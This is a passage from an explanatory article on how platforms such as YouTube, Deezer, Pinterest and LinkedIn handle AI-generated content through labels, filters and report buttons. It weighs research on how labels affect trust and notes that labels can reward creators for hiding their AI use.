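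The experiments mainly measured whether people recognised their feeds and, in the second experiment, how hard they found the sliders to use. They did not test whether people would keep using such a feed for months, or how it would affect a platform's income or creators' pay. The feeds contained only posts that X's ranker had already selected, so a good post that it had left out could not appear. Creators would adapt to the method if a platform adopted it, but they could not do so within a single session.

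### What an AI label does

A label leaves an item online and lets viewers decide what to do. YouTube now labels AI videos even when their makers don't disclose the use of AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. In October 2026, YouTube Music also began labelling songs in which AI played a substantial part.

AI labels seem to reduce the reward for AI content, but they also affect accurate work. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that almost 5,000 participants in the United States and Britain rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This was true even when the headlines were accurate or written by people. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants tended to assume that AI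 had written everything without supervision, so a more specific label might do less harm to a journalist who used AI only to tidy a sentence.

Research on TikTok also found that videos got less engagement when their makers disclosed AI use. Viewers may dislike the label, or TikTok's ranking algorithm may show labelled videos to fewer people.

An AI label describes only an item's origin, so any penalty it brings is for origin too. A careful history documentary with an AI narrator gets the same label as a clip of a creature turning into a spider, and a misleading video made entirely by people gets none. The disclosure model by Wu, Zhang and Mehra predicts a similar problem.

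Labels can also reward people for hiding AI use. Suppose a label reduces a video's views by 10%, and the platform detects and labels 60% of undisclosed AI videos. A creator who discloses loses 10% of their views, while one who hides it loses 6% on average. To remove this advantage, the platform would have to reduce the views of the undisclosed videos it catches by almost 7 more percentage points. Better detection would shrink the advantage, but creators would still lose fewer views on average by hiding AI use as long as detection is imperfect and the label is the only consequence.

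YouTube lets creators correct an AI label they think is wrong, according to iMusician's *YouTube to automatically label AI videos*. But the label is permanent for videos made with YouTube's own tools, such as Veo, and for files whose C2PA metadata, a standard record of how a file was made, shows that they were made entirely with AI. People can remove this metadata, for example by screen-recording the video. The permanent labels are therefore most likely to miss people who want to deceive viewers, because they have a reason to avoid YouTube's tools and remove the metadata.

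### Filters and report buttons

Users can now avoid some AI content themselves. Pinterest lets people limit it in their feeds. Deezer announced in October 2026 that it would add a switch before the end of the year to remove fully AI-generated music from search results. Wendel cites a 2025 survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music.

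That number measures what people say they want, and saying yes to a survey takes less effort than finding a setting. Deezer had no usage figures in October because the switch had not launched, and there seem to be no public figures for Pinterest's option. The switch may also have little effect, because Deezer already keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. It won't hide AI tracks that the detector misses. It will also hide the "related artists" of AI-generated music, which could affect a musician who has released one AI album alongside their own recordings, depending on how Deezer applies it.

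LinkedIn lets people report bad content instead of hiding it. In July 2026 it added a button marked "Seems Like AI Slop", according to 404 Media's story collection *AI Slop*. Hutchinson describes the button as a way to report comments. LinkedIn does not seem to have published how often people use it or what happens after a report.

Readers using the button have to judge both whether AI wrote something and whether it is any good. They may miss a polished but empty post and report someone who writes stiffly in a second language. Trained detectors make the same mistakes, and readers judging by eye may do worse. People can also report someone because they disagree with them.

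YouTube has tried surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reports concerns about the survey's accuracy and about whether Google will use the answers to train its own video models. Asking whether a video was worth watching would measure stated preference more directly, and would apply equally to videos made by people.

The artist Tega Brain offers a more drastic filter, a browser extension called Slop Evader that shows users only web content from before ChatGPT. In a headline, 404 Media described this as surfing "like it's 2022". AI producers would find the filter hard to get round, but it also hides everything honest writers have published since.
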